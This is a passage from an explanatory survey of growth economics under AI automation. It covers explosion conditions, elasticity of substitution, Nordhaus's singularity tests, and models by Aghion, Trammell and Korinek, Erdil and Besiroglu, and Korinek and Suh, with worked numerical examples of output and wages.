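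In a review for The Unjournal of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Philip Trammell treats this as a strong argument for their model with σ below one.

### Explosive growth with automation incomplete

Zeira's model takes the growth of technology as given. Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy in which capital helps to produce ideas, again in a Cobb-Douglas function. Here growth can explode while people still do some of the tasks in both production and research. With a fixed population, and leaving out constants, the two equations are

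Y = A K^α

growth rate of A = K^ξ A^(φ−1)

Here ξ is capital's exponent in research. As in the idea production function introduced earlier, 1 − φ measures how quickly discoveries get harder as technology advances. (Aghion and colleagues also put an exponent on A in the first equation and call it σ, although it has nothing to do with the elasticity. It is one here.)

Trammell and Korinek derive the condition for an explosion by following the effect of better technology on output, capital and then technology again. Suppose that saving keeps capital proportional to output. Then K is proportional to A K^α, which means that K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation gives

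growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

Better technology therefore affects its own growth in two opposite ways. It pays for more capital in research, which speeds up discovery, and it leaves harder discoveries to be made, which slows discovery down. Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, that is, if

ξ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ

If the left side is larger, the result is a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. If the two sides are equal, growth is steady. If the left side is smaller, growth fades unless the population grows.

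If α, ξ and φ all equal one half, for example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so growth explodes even though machines do only half of the production tasks and half of the research tasks. This cannot happen at a fixed level of automation when σ is below one, because labour then limits how high output can go, whereas a Cobb-Douglas function has no such limit.

But a φ of one half is optimistic. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that 1 − φ is about 3 if λ, the exponent on research effort, is one. Growth then explodes only if α exceeds two thirds when ξ is 1, or five sixths when ξ is 0.5. Capital's share of American income is now about a third. By that measure, production would have to be about twice as automated as it is now for growth to explode, even if machines did all the research.

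The Bloom estimate gives only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, about one third, but that is enough to apply the condition. If machines do a fraction f of research tasks, then ξ equals fλ, and α has to exceed 1 − f/3. The two cases above therefore correspond to automating all research tasks and half of them, whatever λ is. A higher ratio lowers the threshold. Trammell and Korinek also cite an estimate of three fifths by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who allow for a decline in average ability as more people become researchers. With that ratio and fully automated research, α would only have to exceed 0.4.

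Growth does not jump from ordinary to explosive at the threshold. If the population grows at rate n, the same equations give long-run growth in A of

λn / (1 − φ − ξ/(1 − α))

whenever the condition for an explosion fails. Income per worker grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast. Take λ and ξ as 1, 1 − φ as 3, and population growth as 1 per cent a year. Income per worker then grows at 1 per cent a year when α is one third, 2 per cent when it is one half, 5 per cent when it is 0.6, and 20 per cent when it is 0.65. At two thirds the formula has no finite answer. An economy slightly short of the threshold would therefore differ from today's almost as much as one slightly beyond it.

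As α approaches one, the left side of the condition grows without limit. Complete automation of production therefore leads to an explosion whenever capital contributes to research, however quickly ideas get harder to find. In his evaluation, Trammell says that a weaker version of this result, in which machines do everything in both production and research, could have been the chapter's headline, but the chapter does not quite state it.

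In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the condition to an economy with several research sectors that benefit from one another's discoveries. Growth explodes if the feedback through technology and the feedback through spending on research together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. Both versions of the condition assume that progress slows because discoveries get harder. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* accepts that this explains most of the slowdown, but notes that many growth theorists explain it differently, and that the condition need not hold if they are right.

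### The history of the proof

The derivation above gives the right threshold but does not prove it, because it assumes that capital stays proportional to output. Capital falls relative to output as growth accelerates, so a proof has to track capital and technology separately.

In their published proof, Aghion and colleagues multiply the growth rates of capital and technology, then use a chain of inequalities to argue that technology's growth rate rises at least as fast as some positive power of technology. Trammell noticed that the last step was wrong and supplied a correct proof, which confirms the condition. Charles Jones credits him in an annotated copy of the chapter, which also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model.

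Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, explains that he had always suspected there was a neater proof than Trammell's and had used the problem to test AI models. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him one in December 2025. It replaces capital and technology with two new variables, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Leaving out constants and depreciation, the equations become

change in k = a^(1/(1−φ))

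change in a = k^(ξ/(1−α))

Each variable now depends only on the other, so the diminishing returns appear in the two exponents. Their product, ξ/((1 − α)(1 − φ)), is the "loop gain", which measures how strongly an improvement reinforces itself. Combining the equations shows that a eventually increases at a rate of at least a constant times a^η, where η is above one exactly when the loop gain is above one. When η is above one, a becomes infinite at a finite date. Depreciation can delay the explosion but cannot prevent it, because it removes only a constant fraction of the capital stock each year while the feedback strengthens without limit.

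These equations also show that the simpler derivation overstates the speed of an explosion. With α at 0.75, ξ at 1 and 1 − φ at 3, that derivation implies that each doubling of technology doubles technology's growth rate. But capital falls behind output as the explosion approaches, and a doubling then raises the growth rate by only about 15 per cent.

### How much depends on σ being exactly one

Cobb-Douglas functions are so common in growth economics that σ = 1 can look like the normal case. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) calls them the workhorse for long-run analysis of whole economies. They are easy to work with, fit the data reasonably well and are not subject to the restriction in Uzawa's theorem.

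The Cobb-Douglas function also has a theoretical justification. Jones has shown that it emerges if the available techniques for combining capital and labour follow Pareto distributions, in which a few techniques are far better than the rest. The shapes of these distributions determine α, whereas in Zeira's model α is the weight of the automated tasks, so Jones's justification does not show that automating a task would raise α.

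Constant income shares are one of the main attractions of the Cobb-Douglas function for ordinary growth theory. In a model of automation, though, assuming them may settle in advance how abundant capital affects labour's share. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which machines build more machines without labour, while a Cobb-Douglas function combines capital and labour to produce consumer goods. If capital grows at 15 per cent a year and α is one third, consumption grows at 5 per cent a year and labour's share never falls. At any other elasticity between capital and labour, one of the two results would fail, and Trammell and Korinek set the example aside because it relies heavily on the Cobb-Douglas case.

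The explosion condition also holds exactly only at σ = 1, but it is still useful when σ is slightly below one. To see how quickly it fails as σ falls, suppose that machines do all the research and three quarters of production tasks, and that 1 − φ is 3. Suppose also that there is just enough capital for firms to want to use machines in all of those production tasks. Capital then earns 75 per cent of income, whatever σ is.

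Capital's share takes the place of α in the condition, so growth keeps accelerating roughly as long as that share stays above two thirds. The share stays at 75 per cent forever if σ between production tasks is one, but capital accumulation gradually lowers it if σ is below one. The table shows how much capital per worker can grow before the share falls to two thirds, assuming no further automation.

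| σ between production tasks | Growth in capital per worker before acceleration ends |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 5-fold |
| 0.9 | 38-fold |
| 0.95 | 2,200-fold |
| 1 | no limit |

At σ = 0.95, the Cobb-Douglas condition remains a good approximation through a very long period of accelerating growth, though the acceleration must eventually end. At σ = 0.5, the approximation breaks down almost immediately. Further automation could make it hold for longer by raising capital's share again. If σ is above one, capital accumulation itself raises capital's share, so the feedback strengthens as the economy grows.

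## The case for explosive growth: an elasticity above one

If machines can replace workers easily enough, adding machines can keep raising output even when the number of workers stays fixed. Unless stated otherwise, σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek see the central question about AI as whether it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth alone. If it does, they expect growth to speed up radically and labour's share of income to fall towards zero under almost any standard assumptions.

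### How capital can drive growth alone

As an economy accumulates capital, output per unit of capital falls, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it. With σ at one or below, it falls towards zero. With σ above one, it falls only to a floor, which in the CES function is a^(1/ρ), where a is the weight on capital. With a saving rate s and a depreciation rate δ, the capital stock can therefore grow for ever, provided that

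s a^(1/ρ) > δ

The long-run growth rate differs between elasticities above and below one. Under perfect substitution, output is AK + BL, and the economy approaches the AK model as the workers' contribution, BL, becomes negligible. Trammell and Korinek describe A, the yearly output of a unit of capital, as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year.

This result is much older than the debate about AI. Robert Solow's 1956 paper, which introduced the standard growth model, includes an example in which σ is 2 and output is (a√K + √L)². With no depreciation, a saving rate of s and a workforce growing at rate n, capital per worker rises forever without technical progress if sa² exceeds n. John Pitchford studied the CES function more generally in 1960. In 1989, Olivier de La Grandville showed that a country's saving rate determines a critical elasticity, above which income per person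 can grow without limit. A year later, Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli let households choose how much to save. In their model, growth continues as long as the return on capital stays high enough to make further saving worthwhile.

The theory fits the past poorly because growth driven by accumulation with σ above one would have pushed capital's share of income towards 100 per cent, whereas the Kaldor facts include a roughly stable capital share. Interest in the theory has revived because AI might raise σ.

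The 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek gives a rule for the effect of such a change, leaving out depreciation. Accumulation alone can make capital grow at sA, while technology raises workers' productivity at rate g. Output grows at the lower of these two rates when σ is below one, because the scarcer input limits it, and at the higher rate when σ is above one. In the latter case, if A also improves, the result is a Type I explosion.

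Inventors' incentives give a reason to expect A to improve. Inventors earn more by making workers more productive while labour is the scarce input, but once machines no longer depend on workers, improving machines pays better because machines are more plentiful. Growth could still stop accelerating if people saved much less, but Trammell and Korinek show that this would require households to become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer, because the return on saving would be rising too.

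The argument holds only if machines can replace labour in making consumer goods as well as in making other machines. If σ is below one in the consumer industries, the stock of machines can multiply while consumption still depends on workers.

Natural resources might also replace labour as the limit on growth. A resource in fixed supply would eventually stop growth if σ between it and other inputs were below one. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely soon, since natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate the Earth receives it from sunlight. They prefer a Cobb-Douglas function, in which resources slow growth without stopping it. With a resource share of 5 per cent, growth no longer accelerates without limit, but it eventually reaches 20 times the rate of technical progress, by the same multiplier as in Zeira's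 model.

### Why an elasticity above one is not enough

Trammell and Korinek ignore depreciation in most of their models, though they acknowledge in a footnote to the 2023 version that depreciation may raise the elasticity needed. A numerical example, newly calculated from the CES function rather than taken from their survey, shows how much difference it makes.

Suppose capital earns a third of income and equals three years' output, people save 21 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. These numbers fit balanced growth of 2 per cent a year. Now suppose σ rises and everything else stays at its starting value, as if AI made machines better at replacing workers but no more productive.

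Under perfect substitution, each extra unit of capital adds a ninth of a unit to yearly output. People save 21 per cent of that, or 2.3 per cent of the original unit, but 5 per cent of the unit wears out each year, so accumulation cannot sustain growth. Without technical progress, output would rise by a total of 25 per cent under perfect substitution, 21 per cent if σ were 2, and 18 per cent if σ were 1, and then stop growing. The elasticity therefore hardly affects how much accumulation alone could raise output today. To keep output growing through accumulation alone, people would have to save more than 45 per cent of it under perfect substitution, and at σ = 2 even saving all of it would not be enough.

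Technical progress helps produce explosive growth only if it raises the output of machines. If it makes only workers more productive, at 2 per cent a year, the economy stays on its old balanced path whatever σ is. If the output of machines improves by 2 per cent a year, accumulation alone can sustain growth after about 38 years under perfect substitution and 93 years at σ = 2. At 10 per cent a year, the waiting times would be about 8 and 19 years. After that point, growth keeps accelerating for as long as technology improves.

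Growth starts to rise well before these dates. The table assumes that technology improves capital by 2 per cent a year but does not improve labour, and that the number of workers stays constant.

| Years elapsed | Growth at σ = 2 | Labour share at σ = 2 | Growth under perfect substitution | Labour share under perfect substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 67% | 1.3% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 58% | 1.9% | 48% |
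| 40 | 1.9% | 49% | 3.1% | 30% |
| 60 | 2.5% | 40% | 5.1% | 13% |
| 80 | 3.4% | 30% | 8.7% | 3% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 20% | 14.2% | 0.4% |

With σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, growth would settle at 1 per cent and labour's share would stay at 67 per cent. For the first few decades, the σ = 2 economy would be hard to tell apart from this one by its growth rate, but the fall in labour's share would be much easier to see.

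### What happens to wages

A falling labour share need not mean falling wages. If technology improves only capital and the CES function has just two inputs, wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker. They grow half as fast at σ = 2 and don't grow at all under perfect substitution. Over the century in the table, output rises 11-fold at σ = 2 and 184-fold under perfect substitution, but workers end up earning more at σ = 2, because their wages rise 3.4-fold there and stay constant under perfect substitution.

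Wages rise at any finite σ because abundant machines still make workers a little more productive. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the capital stock has grown to match the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those with the most similar skills may lose.

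The comparison ignores the possibility that machines take resources away from workers. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, capital can either work alone as robots or serve as equipment for people. When robots improve, investors move capital out of equipment, and people become less productive. If equipment earns a third of income in the sector that employs people, wages rise only if technology improves labour there more than half as fast as it improves robots, which means by more than 5 per cent a year if robots improve by 10 per cent.

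Scarce resources make matters worse for workers. With a resource share of 5 per cent and technology that improves only capital, wages rise in the long run only if σ is below 20. Under perfect substitution, wages fall towards zero because workers compete with a growing number of machines for the same land. The direction of wages is therefore much less certain than the fall in labour's share.

### Nordhaus's two routes to a singularity

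The best-known attempt to find signs of such growth in economic data is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (Nordhaus 2021). Two earlier versions, Nordhaus (2015) and Nordhaus (2017), set out the models and tests in detail, using American data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015. When estimating the date of a singularity, they define it as growth above 20 per cent a year.

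Nordhaus considers two ways in which rapid progress in information technology could raise growth. One is through consumer demand. As in the earlier example with two consumer goods, if σ between information goods and other consumer goods is above one, overall growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector.

The 2015 version illustrates the first route with computers, whose price was falling by about 10 per cent a year relative to other consumer goods. With σ at 1.25, their share of spending would rise from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent in a decade, which is close to what happened. But the larger share would add only 0.06 percentage points to the growth rate of consumption. Even in the very long run, growth could not exceed the computer sector's 10 per cent. Nordhaus called this a demand-side singularity in 2015, but by 2017 he had reserved "singularity" for the other route, where growth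 has no upper limit.

Nordhaus tests the demand route by comparing price changes with spending changes since 1929 in up to 90 categories of consumption. Goods that become relatively cheaper tend to take a smaller share of spending. His 2015 estimates imply an elasticity of demand of about 0.8 across all periods combined. For 1990 to 2013 they imply about 1.2, but too imprecisely to rule out a value below one. Over the long run, these changes in spending have reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In a group of industries with reliable price data, petrol accounts for most of the reduction.

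The supply route depends on σ between capital and labour. Nordhaus simulates an economy with a constant workforce, a σ of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages are growing at 200 per cent a year. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the 2015 version of Nordhaus's paper, notes that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes.

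Nordhaus assumes both the elasticity and the pace of technical progress. *Data-Driven Automation* instead derives how machines improve from the data the economy accumulates. In its model, output becomes infinite at a finite date even when tasks are complements.

### The six supply-side tests

If the supply route is under way, several economic quantities should be changing. The table gives the results from the 2017 version and some figures from the more detailed 2015 tables.

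| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | close to one, and too uncertain to place on either side | ambiguous | none |
| Rising productivity growth | growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | negative | none |
| Rising capital share of income | up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
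| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | negative | none |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | positive | more than 100 years away |
| Rapid productivity growth that official statistics miss | no broad surge in industries that use information technology | negative | none |

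Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and did so again in his 2021 article. The dates in the last column are much weaker evidence than the results. He obtained them by extending past trends until the share in question reached 80 per cent, a method he called primitive. He chose 80 per cent because growth in his simulation passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches that level.

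The 80 per cent mark depends on the simulation's assumptions, especially that machines improve by 10 per cent a year. In the earlier example, with σ = 2 and machines that improve by 2 per cent a year, growth is still below 5 per cent when capital's share reaches 80 per cent. A straight-line projection is also poorly suited to dating an acceleration. And Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise in capital's share, which would remove the basis for the date of 2100.

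Another problem with the test that compares capital with output is that its prediction depends on how one measures capital. Under perfect substitution in the earlier example, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.2 over the century if machines are measured by what they cost to build. If they are measured by what they can do, which is closer to Nordhaus's measure, the ratio rises from 3 to almost 9. Because it cannot exceed 9, its rise slows just as growth takes off.

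Nordhaus argues that better information technology should raise measured productivity in the industries that buy it, even if statisticians underestimate improvements in the technology itself. Productivity growth could still be missed in the information technology that consumers buy directly, which is about 2.5 per cent of GDP. The 2015 version calculates that missing 10 percentage points of yearly productivity growth in these products would hide only 0.025 points of growth in the whole economy. The correct figure is 0.25 points, which is substantial beside measured productivity growth of about 1 per cent. However, Nordhaus regarded 10 points as an extreme assumption, and a constant error would not hide an acceleration.

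Two of the tests in the 2015 version do not appear in the later list. Nordhaus tested for a faster fall in the price of capital relative to wages and for faster wage growth, and found neither. Across the whole economy, real wage growth fell from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 per cent in 2000–13. The wage test could not have detected every kind of explosion, because wages need not rise under perfect substitution.

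### What has happened since

Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 leaves his conclusions unchanged. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* provides the most recent evidence, using 12 indicators updated monthly. As of July 2026, the researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. They rated two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral.

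The two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business capital. Both correspond to tests that were already positive in 2017. The researchers compare each indicator with what they would expect if its trend had stopped in 2010, so an old trend can earn a strong rating by continuing, without speeding up. One of the mild ratings does reflect a change of direction. Information-processing equipment's share of capital had been falling after 1990 in Nordhaus's data, but its share of business equipment has now returned to its early-2000s level.

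The Stanford researchers dropped Nordhaus's comparison of capital with output because they expect the ratio to fall eventually if accumulation drives growth. To measure more directly whether machines can build machines without people, they added the share of spending on electronics that goes to the owners of capital across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 per cent would mean that capital could reproduce itself without labour. The share is flat or falling slightly.

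Productivity is more disputed. Fortune (2026) reported the case for a revival driven by AI. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in America's information and communication industries rose in the third quarter while their employment fell, and inferred that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. But a gain in the industries closest to AI can be too small to change the national figures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break in either labour productivity or total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

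Official statistics may be missing more output than they did when Nordhaus wrote. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2026 that they understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. Nordhaus's check on the industries that use information technology would not reveal this gap, since the missing output belongs to the supplier. Adding 0.3 points would still leave growth far from explosive, but a gap of 2 points would seriously weaken any test based on published GDP.

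Even perfect data might give little warning. In the 2023 version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which engineers already know how to build robots that can do all human work, but the robots cost more than workers, so firms build none and every indicator looks normal. Once robots become cheaper than workers, capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour at the margin, without any earlier rise in the measured elasticity.

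## Whether the elasticity still matters when machines can do every task

When machines do every task, the elasticity between tasks drops out of the production function. (In this section σ means that elasticity, unless another is named.) Without labour, the economy spreads its capital evenly, and each task gets K units. Putting equal amounts into the CES function gives

Y = A [∫ K^ρ di]^(1/ρ) = AK

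for every value of ρ. An elasticity describes what happens when one thing grows relative to another, and here nothing has to. Savers who add 1 per cent to the capital stock add 1 per cent to every task. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, but that doesn't constrain a factory that makes both. The economy becomes an AK model, and growth accelerates without limit if A keeps rising.

People can still work when machines can do every task. If a worker and a unit of capital do the same amount of any task, output is A(K + L), and labor's share of output shrinks as capital accumulates.

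Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves the result for any production function with constant returns to scale, not just CES. Restrepo measures all work in compute, a bundle of computing power and energy. If a machine needs 50 units of compute to match an hour of someone's work, that hour frees 50 units for other uses. People and machines therefore form a single pool of compute, and doubling that pool doubles output however the tasks combine.

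Restrepo assumes that machines can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without bound. Any work that growth depends on rises in value until it is worth automating. Wages then stop rising when they reach the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

If people keep even a small fixed share of the tasks, labour limits growth again. To show how soon this would matter, we use an economy with A = 1, a saving rate of 21 per cent, depreciation of 5 per cent and 99 units of capital per worker. Machines can do either every task or 99 per cent of them. At first, the economy in both cases puts the same amount of work into each task, produces 100 units per worker and grows by 16 per cent a year. The table shows what happens next when σ is 0.5.

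| Years elapsed | Growth with 1% of tasks left to people | Output relative to start, 1% left | Output relative to start, none left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 15% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 8% | 27 | 55 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 63 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 75 | 8.9 million |

An economy where machines do every task and one where people still do 1 per cent of them are almost indistinguishable for a decade. In the long run, the tasks left to people limit how far output can rise, and the limit depends on σ. From the same starting point, output could rise at most 3.2-fold if σ were 0.2 and at most 100 million-fold if σ were 0.8. If machines did every task, σ would not matter.

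### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask how likely automation is to produce very fast growth. They call growth explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 per cent in a year, a definition based on speed, unlike the Type I and Type II labels.

One of their three arguments relies on the feedback between output and research described earlier for the Cobb-Douglas case. They find that if AI can do both production and research, this feedback is strong enough to cause explosive growth as long as doubling the inputs that people can accumulate raises output by about 60 per cent or more.

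Another argument for explosive growth does not rely on technical progress. In this model, AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones, and output is a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and other capital, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour. Investment can therefore increase both inputs. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which implies a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough to meet the condition.

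This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also within the range of estimates, people would have to save their entire income. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to solve that problem, since prices that halve every two and a half years fall tenfold in about eight years. The $15,000 also excludes the cost of robots. They mention industrial systems at around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one at that price, the required saving rate would be 83 per cent.

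Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument is a reply to the bottleneck objection. Let f be the share of tasks that machines cannot do cheaply. If machines supply practically unlimited amounts of all the other tasks, output rises to the limit set by labour in the model of Aghion and colleagues. That limit is 100 times the old level of output when f is 10 per cent and σ is 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks eventually stop growth, but only after a rise that would count as explosive if it happened quickly enough.

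At 30 per cent growth a year, output takes 17 and a half years to rise 100-fold. In the case they consider pessimistic, where f is 25 per cent and σ is one third, output rises only eightfold, and would have to do so within eight years to grow at that rate. They concede that a combination like this could plausibly block explosive growth, for instance if AI systems proved so unreliable that people had to supervise much of their work.

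They also concede that the supply of machines may be far from unlimited. If AI adds only nine times the existing input to each automated task, output rises at most tenfold even with full automation. They estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. Even if automation is slow, they argue, its effects would still be concentrated near the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable. This is true if machines take over a constant number of tasks each year, but not if they take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks.

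The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a blog post about these arguments, objects that AK models rest on a knife edge. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually stop growth unless technology improves. This is correct, but it can take a very long time. With an exponent of 0.95, the growth rate, before depreciation, halves only after capital has grown about a millionfold. With 0.9, capital must grow about a thousandfold, and with 0.7, about tenfold. The objection is therefore serious if returns diminish strongly, but unimportant for the coming decades if they diminish slightly.

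The post also cites Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants has made each additional worker worth little. This does not happen in Erdil and Besiroglu's model because equipment multiplies along with the workers. Qatar better illustrates the risk from inputs that do not multiply, such as land or good institutions.

The post also argues that increasing returns in each industry need not add up to increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but customers tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza are not ideas for making hamburgers. This weakens the argument from research but not the argument from cheap AI workers, which assumes only constant returns. The post's other main objection, that human consumers limit what is worth producing, belongs with the discussion of demand. To support it, the post quotes the finding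 of Aghion and colleagues that growth can stay balanced "even with nearly complete automation", but that finding does not carry over to complete automation.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all work arrives. They warn against multiplying the probabilities of the separate objections, because several depend on a low σ and would tend to succeed or fail together.

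### How complex the hardest tasks are

Whereas Aghion and colleagues assume a path for automation, Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive one from the computing power that tasks require. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) They break work down into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine would need for each. They then assume that the complexity of the most complex task machines can manage grows at a constant exponential rate, as in Moore's law. At this level of detail, they argue, innovation creates no new tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, was a new job, but it consists of old activities such as reading, evaluating and deciding whether to try again.

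The outcome then depends on how the complexity of tasks is distributed. If it follows a Pareto distribution, which has an endless tail of harder tasks, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The model of Aghion and colleagues assumes this constant fraction to produce balanced growth but gives no reason for it, and the Pareto distribution supplies one. But the tail has to be very thick. For machines to take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year while computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase in computing power must allow them to do only 18 per cent of the tasks that people still do. Korinek and Suh also report that the computing power used in the most advanced AI systems has been doubling about every six months. With the same tail, that pace would raise the rate of automation to 4 per cent a year and, if σ is 0.5, raise growth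 from 2 per cent to 8 per cent.

The alternative is a distribution with an upper bound, which Korinek and Suh justify by the finite computing capacity of the human brain. Machines can then do every task from a definite date.

Labour can stop limiting output before machines can do every task. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, firms gain from automation only while there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task. Once the share of tasks automated exceeds K/(K + L), some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks. Wages then equal the return on a unit of capital, output is A(K + L), and further automation does not raise it. The threshold K/(K + L) does not depend on σ. With ten units of capital per worker, it is 91 per cent of tasks.

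The elasticity σ does affect the fall in wages on the way to the threshold. In an example from Korinek and Suh, with σ at 0.2 and ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines do about 83 per cent of the tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before the threshold.

Capital accumulation raises the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether automation outpaces accumulation. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, an economy without labour would grow at 18 per cent a year. If machines take over more than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages stagnate and labour's share of income falls to zero, even though people never run out of tasks. If automation is slower, wages keep growing. With σ at 0.5, they grow fastest when the automation rate is 9 per cent. Below that rate, the tasks left to people limit growth, as in the balanced case. Between 9 and 18 per cent, capital becomes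 the scarce input, and wages grow more slowly than output. Korinek and Suh state that labour's share tends to one in this range, but their growth rates imply that it tends to zero. At σ = 0.8, wage growth would peak at an automation rate of only 3.6 per cent.

They simulate four scenarios, all with σ at 0.5.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | shrink by 1% a year, without end | grows by about 2% a year | rise roughly with output |
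| Baseline AGI | none after 20 years | growth reaches 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | none after 5 years | takes off sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | shrink rapidly, then slowly | grows rapidly, then depends on the remaining tasks | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The first two rows have the same elasticity, but long-run growth is nine times as fast in the second. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that task complexity and the pace of AI progress determine output and wages in these scenarios.

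The wage results are less secure than the growth results. Under Korinek and Suh's parameters, full automation leaves wages permanently 64 per cent below their starting level, partly because they hold A constant. Trammell and Korinek add that we cannot infer from past data how far wages would fall. The same data fit both an economy in which labour has a large weight in production and one in which each worker is highly productive, but wages in the two economies would differ once machines can do everything.

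### When data determine what machines can do

In *Data-Driven Automation*, where machines learn tasks from data, σ helps determine whether automation becomes complete. Every unit of a task that a person or machine performs adds to the data. The productivity of capital in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data accumulated for that task and η lies between zero and one.

The critical value of σ is 1/η. Firms divide capital among the automated tasks so that each task's output is proportional to its productivity raised to the power σ. Productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is the task's stock of data, so output is proportional to D^(ση). Output is also the flow of new data, so a task's data grows at a rate proportional to D^(ση − 1). The exponent is negative when σ is below 1/η, so tasks with little data catch up, and positive when σ is above 1/η, so tasks with plenty of data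 pull further ahead.

When tasks are complements, machines end up doing practically everything. The proof is by contradiction. If automation stopped short of that, the Baumol effect would make capital ever cheaper relative to labour, and data would make capital ever more productive in the tasks people still did, so firms would eventually switch to machines for those tasks too. When tasks are substitutes and differ enough in how well they use data, firms concentrate capital on the tasks machines already do best, and people permanently keep some of the others.

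This reverses the usual role of complementarity. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a low σ protects labour's share of income because people's tasks remain essential. Here, a low σ keeps the economy doing a lot of those tasks, which generates the data that train machines to take them over. Long-run wages stagnate when σ is below 1/η and rise without limit when it is above. However, this critical value does not separate bounded from explosive growth. An economy with a high σ can grow without automating everything, since it can do without the tasks that lag behind.

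Full automation arrives very slowly if the capital stock is fixed. The share of tasks left to people falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, each 16-fold increase in t halves that share and only doubles output. The model produces the finite-time explosion mentioned earlier only when people save and add to the capital stock.

The condition on σ also disappears if data from each task help machines with every other task, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks. Automation then becomes complete at any elasticity. This result depends on the assumption that more data always make machines more productive, without an upper limit. *Data-Driven Automation* bases this on the finding that the errors of AI models fall steadily as training data grow. It also assumes that productivity in a job is the inverse of the error rate, and calls that assumption substantial.

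### Limits that remain after full automation

Machines may take over a task and still get better at it only slowly. Aghion and colleagues contrast computing, which has become enormously faster, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. They suggest that even with a superintelligence, growth might still depend on slowly improving tasks like power generation.

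The CES function shows what such tasks would limit. If machines do everything and the productivity of capital in task i is a_i, output is

Y = K [∫ a_i^(σ−1) di]^(1/(σ−1))

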